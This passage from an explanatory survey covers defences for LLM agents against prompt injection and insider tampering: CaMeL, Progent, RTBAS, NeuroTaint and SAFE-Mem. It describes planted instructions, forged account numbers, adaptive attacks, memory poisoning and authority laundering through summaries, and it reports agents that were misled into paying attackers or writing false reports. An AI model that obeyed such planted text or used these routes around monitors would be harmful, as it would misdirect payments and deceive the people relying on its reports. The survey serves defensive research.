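3. Before sending anything, it runs the policy for that tool. The policy is a short piece of code that checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

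Someone could post a message telling the agent to forward the whole channel to an outsider. The reading model might try to follow the instruction, but it has no tools and no line of the program forwards the channel, so the attack can only make it return a wrong address.

The tags exist to deal with that wrong address. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the split between two models, and the CaMeL researchers showed that the split alone doesn't stop an attacker from changing the values in a tool call the user wanted. A policy can use the tags to refuse any recipient that came from an untrusted source. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule of this kind for direct messages. But it would also block the program above when nobody had tampered with anything, because Bob's address always comes from the channel.

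### What CaMeL costs and leaks

According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the original results, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found a much larger loss with five other models. Without an attack, CaMeL completed 26 to 53 percent of tasks, while undefended agents completed 63 to 90 percent. Most of the five were small models, which may write worse programs. The researchers also left out AgentDojo's office tasks, where the right steps rarely depend on untrusted text and a fixed plan should work best.

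The CaMeL paper also reports *side channels* in its own system, which reveal secrets through a program's visible behaviour instead of its output. It demonstrates two, one through an indirect dependence on private data and one through an error the attacker triggers. It also discusses a third, based on timing, which CaMeL's software reduces. These leaks threaten secrets more than payments. An employee is probably better placed than a stranger to exploit them, since employees can often see which shared pages an agent opened and whether its job failed.

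### Progent's rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks every tool call against a list of rules before it runs. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments. For the purchasing agent, a rule might allow a payment only if the account is on a fixed list and the amount is at most $50,000. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A company can also set permanent prohibitions that the rules for a particular task can't override.

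A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request before the agent reads anything, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions are in an email titled "TODOs for the week." The instructions are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account.

| What the agent has just done | Change to the rules | Result |
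|---|---|---|
| Received the request | Allow a search for that one email | Starting rules |
| Read the to-do list | Also allow reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages | Wider, so it needs approval |
| Looked up the Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | Narrower, so it takes effect at once |
| Read a planted request to forward the inbox | Allow outgoing email, if the request fools the model | Wider, so it needs approval |

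No language model decides whether a change is wider or narrower. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a logic solver checks whether the new policy *P*′ satisfies:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If it does, the change takes effect automatically. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if planted text has misled the model that writes the rules. But the solver treats the second and fourth rows of the table the same way, since both changes widen the rules after the agent has read an email. Whoever approves these changes has to know which email the user wanted the agent to follow.

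On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Progent cut the success rate from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules. Shi and colleagues set the software to approve every wider rule, to imitate a careless user, so this result doesn't depend on the guarantee about approvals. The starting rules alone cut the rate to 2.5 percent, because many AgentDojo requests make clear which tools the job needs. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the changes needed approval, which suggests reviewing them wouldn't take much work.

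Progent is also easier to add to an existing agent. CaMeL requires a company to rebuild the agent around the interpreter, while Progent can run as a separate program between the agent and its tools.

### False facts inside a fixed plan

Suppose Ana in finance asks the purchasing agent to pay a saved invoice in which another employee has changed the account number. A CaMeL program would read the invoice, extract the account number and the amount, and pay. The plan would run exactly as written, but the money would go to the wrong account unless the payment policy checked where the account number came from. Progent's starting rules would presumably allow a payment, because Ana asked for one. They would stop this payment only if they listed the permitted accounts.

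Ma and colleagues show how easily a false fact can replace a planted instruction. In one of their banking tests, a bill contained a false account number but no sentence that read like a command. A filter trained to detect planted instructions let the bill through, and the agent paid the attacker.

CaMeL did much better in the same tests because its policies check the source of each argument. None of the 144 banking attacks succeeded with any of the five models. But CaMeL completed at most 44 percent of the legitimate banking tasks. In 11 of those 16 tasks, the user relies on a document for details such as the payee or the amount, so a strict rule on sources also blocks many legitimate payments.

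As with FIDES, this protection fails if the company treats its shared drive as trusted. It also wouldn't stop the salesperson's $40,000 claim for an approved supplier, where the account number is correct.

An agent may report false sales figures without taking any consequential action. If Bob, the sales director in the Copilot test, asked for last quarter's figures, CaMeL could follow its plan perfectly and still show him Eve's numbers. Both systems' designers treat attacks that change only the agent's answer as out of scope. CaMeL's tags could still help, because the interpreter records where each value came from. The software could show Bob the source of each figure, or refuse figures from reports that anyone outside sales management can edit.

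Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing protection *judgment integrity*, and argue that neither CaMeL nor Progent provides it. Let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision about request *q* after it reads document *d*. Adding irrelevant material *δ* to the document, such as praise for a paper the agent is reviewing, should not change the decision:

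*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

An agent that met this standard could still mislead Bob, because the definition covers only additions that wouldn't change a correct reader's answer. A careful analyst who had only Eve's report would also get the figures wrong.

### When the document contains the plan

CaMeL's planning model must choose the steps before anyone opens the documents. Whether it can do so depends on how much the user leaves to them. Ma and colleagues sort requests into three groups:

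- Fully specified requests contain everything the agent needs, such as a new address to put on file.
- Requests with open details name the action but leave some values to a document, such as "pay the bill in this file".
- Requests with open actions leave the action itself to a document, such as "do everything on my to-do list".

"Deal with this ticket" and "follow the runbook" belong in the last group. A *runbook* is a document that lists the steps for a recurring job, such as restoring a failed server.

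AgentDojo has very few tasks like these. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts 6 among AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to plan as it goes. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, also picked out six such tasks and found that CaMeL completed none of them. CaMeL's 77 percent is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle tickets.

Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds on the way, such as a notice to log in first. Without an attack, the agents completed the following shares:

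| Model | Undefended | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 3% | 0% |

CaMeL failed because its program couldn't change. Progent can change its rules, but the model that writes them often chose the wrong permissions. These tasks come with 33 tools on average, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo, and the mistakes built up over long tasks until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool.

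A planning model can prepare for more situations by writing more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer. Their programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

Branches might work better for tickets, since many tickets fall into a few types. The IT department could list the types, and the planning model could prepare a branch for each, plus a final branch that passes anything else to a person. The text of a ticket would determine which branch runs but couldn't add a new one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, calls this influence *branch steering* and doesn't count it as a violation. But branch steering may be all an insider needs, as when Dan falsely confirms that work is finished.

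A runbook is different, because the planning model has to read it to know the steps. A policy on sources could allow this if everyone who can edit the runbook has authority over the job:

*W*(runbook) ⊆ people authorised to do the job

Qu and colleagues accept that a user who says "follow this recipe" authorises the actions in it, within the scope of the request. But the user may not realise that 5,000 coworkers can edit the recipe, so the software should check who can edit it before the planning model reads it. Most tickets would fail this check, but they could still select a branch of the plan or supply a value.

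A policy on sources can also give a guarantee about individual values. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, a tool sends an email only if the email's subject and body are trusted, and the theory guarantees that untrusted inputs haven't affected either. An ordinary agent couldn't meet this condition after reading an untrusted document, but a CaMeL program can, because the planning model writes the subject and body without seeing any documents.

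The purchasing agent could apply the same policy to account numbers, which would work if Ana named the supplier in her request. If the supplier's name came from a ticket, the policy would block the payment, as the writer-set rule did.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole program before it runs. In their security example, a program that isolates a computer from the network must first get approval from the incident team. A company could similarly require finance's approval on every path through a program that leads to a payment. If a path lacks the approval step, the software reports the problem to the planning model, which can rewrite the program before the agent acts.

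### Tests by attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look stronger than it is. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study in which Nasr and colleagues tested twelve model-level defences, such as filters and special training. Attack success rates for most of them were originally reported as near zero, but attackers who knew the defence and adapted to it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. As Ma and colleagues point out, none of the twelve restricts the agent's actions from outside the model, so the study doesn't show how CaMeL or Progent would do.

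In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to run the agent and write the rules. Averaged over three runs, the attack succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent with it. When they rewrote the attack by hand to mislead the model that writes the rules, it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

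The researchers tested only one weak model with one attack template, which establishes very little. They suspect that their rewritten attack did worse because its softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the 2.6 percent may be due as much to a poor attack as to a good defence. They used only eight user tasks in each of three areas, and in one area no attack worked even without Progent. They also work for a company that builds products on this type of defence.

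Ma and colleagues ran a broader test with a program that rewrites attacks automatically. The program had six rounds to improve each attack, and its only feedback was how often each version had worked. The researchers gave it no information about which defence the agent had, so an employee who had read the company's rules might do better. To save money, they also tuned the attacks against a version of Progent with a cheaper model writing the rules, which probably made the attacks weaker.

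| Test | Attacks | Success when undefended | With Progent | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o | Fixed | 39.9% | 1.0% | Not tested |
| Narisetty and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 25.8% | 4.2% | Not tested |
| Narisetty and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Rewritten by hand | Not tested | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Ma and colleagues, five models | Rewritten by a program | 1.8–52.4% | 0.5–7.7% | 0.0–1.8% |

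CaMeL's few failures all came from travel tasks. Progent was less effective on requests with open actions than it was overall. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5 of the 24 attacks on such requests succeeded (about 21 percent), compared with 4.6 percent of all attacks on that model.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, tested both systems in November on the 60 tasks from AgentDyn, with fixed attacks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it also completed no tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 50.4 to 11.8 percent and completed 3 tasks, compared with 27 for the undefended agent. On Qwen3.5-35B, attacks succeeded 91 percent of the time with Progent and 32 percent without it. It's hard to see how a system that blocks tool calls could nearly triple the attack success rate, so this may well be a fault in the reproduction.

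The same researchers used AI to search for better defence software. The version they selected completed 28 tasks with GPT-4o-mini and let through 3.0 percent of the fixed attacks. But they also used AI to search for new attacks, and 43 of the 82 it found worked against all four versions of the defence they were tried on.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, built four monitors that, like CaMeL and Progent, check tool calls from outside the model. They tested these monitors, but not CaMeL or Progent, with two open-weight Qwen2.5 models against fixed attacks. A monitor that checked only which tool the agent was using let through 42 percent of attacks with the smaller model and 67 percent with the larger one. The strictest monitor, which limited each task to particular calls and arguments, let through 1.3 percent and 7.7 percent, respectively.

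All the attacks that got past the strictest monitor came from one task, in which the agent had to write a report on pressure readings and the planted text got it to write a false one. With the larger model, this happened in all 12 attempts. Stricter checks on the arguments couldn't have prevented it, because the task required the agent to write a report. The researchers simulated having a person review such actions after the agent had read untrusted text. This reduced the remaining harm by 62 percent, but they had to assume how often the reviewer would miss something.

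As a next step, Narisetty and colleagues propose testing attacks that use only permitted actions. Such attacks would be closer to the fraud cases in the Secret Service files, where most insiders used access they already had.

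## Following influence through the model and its memory

Even when an agent's actions are restricted, colleagues and other agents need to know how far to trust the summaries, notes and reports it writes. The label on each text therefore has to reflect everything that influenced it. In an ordinary program, the code shows which values affect a result. If a line adds *price* and *tax* to get *total*, the total depends only on those two values. In a language model, any word in the context can affect the output, so the safe rule, which FIDES uses, is to give the output the least trusted label in the context.

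### One low passage among twenty

Suppose Ana in finance asks the purchasing agent whether an $8,000 order needs a second quote. A search returns twenty passages. Nineteen come from pages that only finance can edit, so they have level 2. The other comes from a wiki page about desk chairs that any employee can edit, so it has level 1. The agent answers that the order needs a second quote, because finance's limit is $5,000. The safe rule gives this answer the level

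min(2, 2, …, 2, 1) = 1

The agent then can't use its own correct answer to justify a payment, even though the chair page didn't influence that answer. Low integrity labels spread through operating systems in much the same way.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, tried to keep only the labels that mattered. For Ana's question, their method would work as follows:

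1. The model answers from all twenty passages.
2. The software measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from the nineteen finance passages alone.
3. If the likelihood barely drops, the software discards the chair page and runs the model again on the nineteen.
4. Ana gets the second answer, with level 2.

The measure in step 2 is *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the (geometric) average probability that the model gives each token of the answer. If *C* is the full set of passages and *S* is the smaller set, the software accepts *S* when

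perplexity(answer | *S*) − perplexity(answer | *C*) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the developer picks. Siddiqui and colleagues used 0.2 in their test on agents. If the average probability is 0.80 with all twenty passages and 0.78 with nineteen, perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.28, and the software can drop the chair page. If the chair page had supplied the answer, the probability might fall to 0.30. Perplexity would then rise to 3.33, and the software would keep the page and its low label.

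The researchers tested this with two sizes of Llama 2, which is now a very old model. They wrote 40 agent conversations, and in 20 of them the answer didn't need the low-integrity document. The method raised the label in 17 of those 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one. On questions about news articles, the method with the smaller model raised 57 percent of the labels it could have raised. In 23 percent of the cases where it raised a label, it had dropped an article the answer needed.

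Those mistakes make the answer worse but not unsafe, because the model writes the second answer without the dropped article. The guarantee comes entirely from running the model again, so if the software skipped step 3 and put the higher label on the first answer, the label would be only as reliable as the estimate.

The method has other weaknesses inside a company. If a trusted page repeats a claim from an untrusted one, the software can drop the untrusted page and keep the claim. Siddiqui and colleagues regard this as a natural way to endorse information, which is fair if the trusted writer checked the claim. But if Ana pasted Dan's claim into a finance page without checking it, the software loses the record that it came from Dan. Writer sets also make the search take more computation. With two trust levels, the software needs only one comparison, but twenty passages by twenty different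 people have 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million. The search skips many of them, but sometimes too many remain to check.

The researchers also mention a simpler option for payments. If the company knows in advance that an answer needs level 2, it can retrieve only level-2 passages.

### RTBAS: mask what the next step doesn't need

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by using a *screener*, which picks out the parts of the context that the agent's next step depends on. The software combines the labels of those parts and masks everything with a label worse than the combined one. The model chooses its next step from what remains. If the combined label is too low for the tool the model chooses, the software asks the user.

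For Ana's question, a good screener would pick the finance pages, and the software would mask the chair page. If the next step were a payment based on Dan's ticket, the screener should pick the ticket too, and the software would ask Ana before paying.

The researchers built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the context and lists the relevant parts. The other uses attention scores, which measure how strongly a model's output draws on each part of its input. These scores aren't available from commercial models, so a small open model computes them, and a trained classifier uses them to label each part as relevant or not. The classifier was right 81 percent of the time on test data.

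As in the 2024 method, a wrong estimate can't let masked text steer the agent. If the screener picks too much, the user gets needless questions. If it picks too little, the agent lacks information it needs, such as a colleague's warning that a supplier has gone bankrupt.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. The tests didn't simulate a user, so the software skipped any action that needed confirmation. Under attack, the agent completed less than 1 percent fewer tasks with the language-model screener and about 3 percent fewer with the attention screener. Without an attack, the losses were 10 and 7.4 percent. The agents completed only 22 and 33 percent of Slack tasks, because many of them require the agent to act on what it reads on web pages. RTBAS also roughly doubled the time and tokens needed for the banking tasks.

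Tracking missed one attack because the planted instruction was in text that the user had written and the software had labelled as high-integrity. Zhong and colleagues call this a major limitation of every system based on labels. The attack was a single unusual case in the benchmark, but this kind of failure would be routine in a company that trusts everything on its shared drive.

### "Ghost in the Agent": tracking influence by meaning

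Masking requires a decision before each step. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, instead examine the agent's log after it has finished. Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for links between each untrusted source and each sensitive tool call, starting with the cheapest test:

- It adds a unique code to each source and checks whether the code turns up in the call.
- It looks for shared wording.
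- It compares meanings, first with the whole source and then with short pieces of it, so that one bad paragraph doesn't get lost in a long page.
- If none of these finds a link, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained nothing relevant.

The last test is for sources that change what the agent does even though none of their words appear in its output. In one example, a poisoned search result tells the agent to send its research to an outside website before running any code. The agent sends only its own research, so comparing what it sent with the search result finds no match. NeuroTaint also stores labels with the agent's saved notes, which lets it connect a document read in one session to a report written several days later in another.

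The researchers wrote 400 test scenarios, half of which contained a real link. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 links and raised 16 false alarms. It missed 10 links where the agent had reworded the text repeatedly or stored it for later, and 3 where the source had only changed the agent's decision.

For comparison, their version of FIDES found 108 links and raised 106 false alarms. These results probably make FIDES look worse than it is, because it is meant to block risky calls, not to determine whether text had an effect. Their version also flagged nothing in 4 of the 20 agent frameworks tested, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and looks more like a set-up problem than a weakness in the method.

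NeuroTaint gives no guarantee, because nothing removes the text it fails to link. Its thresholds for similar wording and meaning are fixed, so an employee could keep rewording a ticket until it fell below them. The last test relies on one model to predict what another would have done and to rate its own confidence in that prediction. Cai and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the system, and they assume the attacker is an outsider who writes web pages and emails.

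Even a perfect version would flag nearly every payment by the purchasing agent, since an honest ticket influences its payment as much as a false one. The tool would be more useful after a fraud, when an investigator wants to know which of 300 tickets led to a particular payment.

### A proof instead of an estimate

*The LLMbda Calculus* doesn't estimate influence at all. It defines a very small programming language for agents, in which every value has a label, and proves a property called *noninterference*: changing the untrusted inputs can't change the trusted outputs. Write *e*₀ ∼ *e*₁ for two programs that are identical except in their untrusted data, and let *v*₀ and *v*₁ be their results. The theorem states that if both programs finish, then

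*e*₀ ∼ *e*₁ ⟹ *v*₀ ∼ *v*₁

The theorem protects the subject and text of an email that a CaMeL-style agent writes before it reads any documents. In the researchers' demonstration, a user asks for a meeting reminder to go to whoever sent the last email, and an attacker has added a note to that email saying the meeting is cancelled. An ordinary agent sends a cancellation, while the protected agent sends the reminder. The recipient's address comes from the email, so it can still be wrong.

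The proof assumes conditions that real agents don't fully meet. The model must produce the same output whenever it gets the same text, but the output of commercial models is usually partly random. All the data must also be in the program from the start, but a company's agent fetches it from other systems. The theorem doesn't cover programs that never finish, so an attacker might still be able to keep a job from finishing.

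With more than two labels, even checking a label can leak information, so the proof covers only restricted kinds of check, including one that halts the program if the label is wrong. A company that labelled text by writer would need to restrict its checks in the same way.

The theorem is also restrictive, because once a model has read untrusted text, everything it writes later in the same conversation is untrusted too. The answer to Ana's question about the second quote therefore stays at level 1 if the chair page ever enters the conversation. The remedy is to have a quarantined model read the untrusted text and return its answer as an untrusted value.

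### How one sentence loses its author

These methods can label an agent's output as it writes. But agents also reuse what they wrote earlier. Suppose Dan puts this false sentence in a ticket: "Finance has agreed to pay Hartley Design without a second approval." Ana then asks her agent to work through the week's tickets.

| What happens | Author the software is likely to record | People behind the sentence |
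|---|---|---|
| Dan files the ticket | Dan | Dan |
| The agent summarises its context to save space | Ana, if the summary goes in as a user message | Dan and Ana |
| The agent saves a note for next time | The agent | Dan and Ana |
| The agent adds the point to a purchasing guide, using Ana's account | Ana | Dan and Ana |
| A second agent reads the guide and passes the point to a helper agent | Ana, or whoever is using the second agent | Dan, Ana and that user |

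Each step produces new text, and labels on the old text don't carry over unless software copies them. The wording also changes. The first summary might read "Hartley Design: no second approval needed", which omits that this was somebody's claim. By the fourth row, the claim is in a finance document under a finance employee's name, and a payment rule based on recorded authors would accept it without Dan having to lie again.

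*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term *authority laundering* for cases where a piece of evidence gains the power to authorise something. This can happen without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) mentions a user of OpenAI's Codex who reported that a summary had turned the assistant's own plan into the user's authorisation.

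### Summaries in the user's place

Fei and colleagues studied the case in the second row of the table in detail. When a long conversation nears the model's limit, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software inserted the summary as a user message.

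Compaction undermines defences like Progent, which write an agent's permissions from the user's latest message. Progent normally does this once per session, but in a test with two requests per session, the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions. When Progent wrote new permissions for each request, the agent completed it in 41. However, writing permissions for each request means that after a compaction, Progent reads the model's summary as the user's request.

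In one example, a user asks about spending in March, and the agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment. The summary then lists the blocked payment as an unfinished task, and Progent writes a new permission for that exact payment. When a small model wrote the summaries, attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it.

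The results depended heavily on the instructions for writing the summary. With Gemini CLI's instructions, the summaries recorded that Progent had blocked the transfer, and only 3 of the 20 that kept the attacker's account number led to a permission naming it. With OpenHands's instructions, the summaries listed the transfer as pending work, and 9 of the 11 that kept the number led to such a permission.

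Newer models labelled planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of 220 summaries, but they rarely marked false facts. In the most worrying test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice contained a different account number and no instructions. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions written from the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91 percent of cases, while those written from the user's own words never did. When a newer model wrote the permissions from the summary, the figure was still 59 percent. An agent acting on such permissions paid the wrong account in 33 of 80 runs.

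A better summary can't fully solve this, because text alone doesn't show who wrote it. Let *p*_L be the chance that a system accepts an account number from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's record. If the system sees only text, then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV

where TV (total variation distance) measures how different the two kinds of record look, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If TV is 0.1, a system that accepts 95 percent of genuine records must accept at least 85 percent of forged ones. An employee who has seen hundreds of the company's real notices can get TV close to 0.

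The researchers' solution gives the agent and the permission-writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the permission-writer sees only the user's own words:

1. When a user's message arrives, the software attaches a code, computed with a secret key, that fixes the exact words and their place in the conversation.
2. At compaction, it copies all these messages unchanged.
3. Before anyone writes new permissions, it checks that every message is present, unaltered and in order. If a check fails, the agent gets no permissions at all.

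Checking the words alone wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could replay an old payment request or leave out a later cancellation. In 40 attacked tasks, 7 of the attacker's actions succeeded without this protection, and none did with it while the agent read the summary. Eight kinds of attack on the protection also failed. The agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks when it received the summary as tool output, and 27 without compaction.

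OpenAI made a similar change to the model that reviews Codex's actions. Since 15 October, that model has treated summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues found that their own version of this simpler approach worked while everything stayed inside one program, but failed when the conversation passed through a file the agent could edit.

Neither approach helps if the user lets a document supply a detail, as when Ana writes "pay the amount on the invoice". The protection also treats anything a user types or pastes as that user's own words, so it would preserve Dan's request if Dan were using the agent.

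### Memory that records what a claim may do

Saved notes last longer than summaries, and an agent may retrieve one weeks later for an unrelated job. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, split an agent's memory into single claims and give each one three labels. The *kind* is what the claim would do if the agent accepted it, in increasing order of force:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

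The *authority* is the strongest kind that the claim's source can establish. A user's own message can establish anything up to a permission, while a document or web page can establish only a description. The *scope* lists whom that authority covers. A claim counts as the weaker of its kind and its authority:

level = min(kind, authority)

Dan's sentence about Hartley Design is of the kind "permission", but the agent read it in a ticket, so its authority is only "description". The agent may tell Ana that a ticket contains this claim, but it must not act as if finance had agreed.

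When a model extracts a claim from several texts at once, the claim gets the lowest authority among them. This also applies to the agent's own answers when it saves them, so rewriting a claim can't raise its authority. Only a user's explicit request to remember something can raise it, and only up to the kind the user asked for.

The researchers tested SAFE-Mem on thousands of attempts to plant false preferences, policies and permissions in an agent's memory. With GPT-5.6-terra, the results included:

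| Memory system | Attacks that succeeded | Requests to remember something that the agent honoured |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.7% | 75.9% |
| Louck's system | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% |

Louck's system rejects whole memories that came from outside sources, so it also loses most of what users wanted to keep. SAFE-Mem stored the planted claim in 38 percent of attacks but gave it to the model in only 1.1 percent. Rewriting the attacks to target SAFE-Mem raised their success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points in tests on three other models. SAFE-Mem was weaker when a document only suggested something about the user, and the agent still stated it as fact in about half of those cases.

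Another test is closer to the insider problem, because the attacker and the victim share the agent's memory. The agent answers questions about patient records, and the attacker plants examples that lead it to look up the wrong patient. With SAFE-Mem, the agent wrote code for the wrong patient on 72 percent of the victim's questions, slightly more often than with no defence. But the final check blocked all of that code, because the patient number came only from another user's memories. Without the scope label, 44 percent of the attacks ran.

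Giving each user a separate memory also blocked every attack, but it removed 71 percent of the memories the agent would have used to answer honest questions, compared with 2 percent for SAFE-Mem. SAFE-Mem protected the victims, but they still didn't get the right record.

In SAFE-Mem, users have authority only over themselves, so Ana could set her own preferences but not a payment rule for all 5,000 employees. A company would have to change the scope label to include scopes such as "finance, for payments". Li and colleagues also do not cover plain falsehoods. If Ana is wrong about the quote limit and asks the agent to remember it, the agent stores her mistake with her full authority.

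### What a document store would have to record

A wiki or shared drive normally records who saved each version of a page. To keep Dan's name attached to his sentence, it would need to record more:

| Event | What the store records |
|---|---|
| Someone types text | The exact words and the account, as confirmed by the server |
| Someone pastes text | The passage it came from and that passage's writers, or "source unknown" |
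| An agent summarises or rewrites text | Everyone behind every text in its context, including the person who asked |
| Someone endorses a passage | Who did so, which exact version they read, and what others may use it for |

The agent's citations aren't enough for the third row. Santos-Grueiro points out that a tool's name can come from a trusted list even when an attacker's text led the model to choose that tool. Similarly, Dan's ticket could make an agent leave a warning out of the purchasing guide without any of his words appearing in the guide. The record therefore has to cover everything in the model's context.

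Lists recorded that way for whole documents grow very quickly. An agent's note that draws on twenty documents by different people has twenty names. A report based on twenty such notes could have 400, and a guide based on twenty such reports could have 8,000, which is more than the company employs. To avoid this, the store would need a list for each passage, and the agent would have to write the passages separately. For the purchasing guide, it could write the payment rules in a new context that contained only finance documents, then summarise the tickets in another. The rules would carry only the names of finance staff, and Dan's name would stay with the ticket summary.

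Endorsements need to be equally narrow. In Santos-Grueiro's system, trusted software can approve a value from an untrusted text for one field of one kind of action. For example, a file name from an error log can specify which file to edit, but it can't mark the change as approved. In tests on 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action got through, and the agent completed 231 of the tasks safely. A document store could let Ana confirm the amount in Dan's ticket without confirming his claim about the second approval.

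Copying by people is the hardest event to record. The store could recognise pasted text when the wording matches, and NeuroTaint's comparison of meanings could suggest a source when the wording differs. But if Ana retypes Dan's claim from memory, the store can only record it as hers. The editor could at least prompt her to confirm any change to the payment rules and show her the similar sentence in Dan's ticket.
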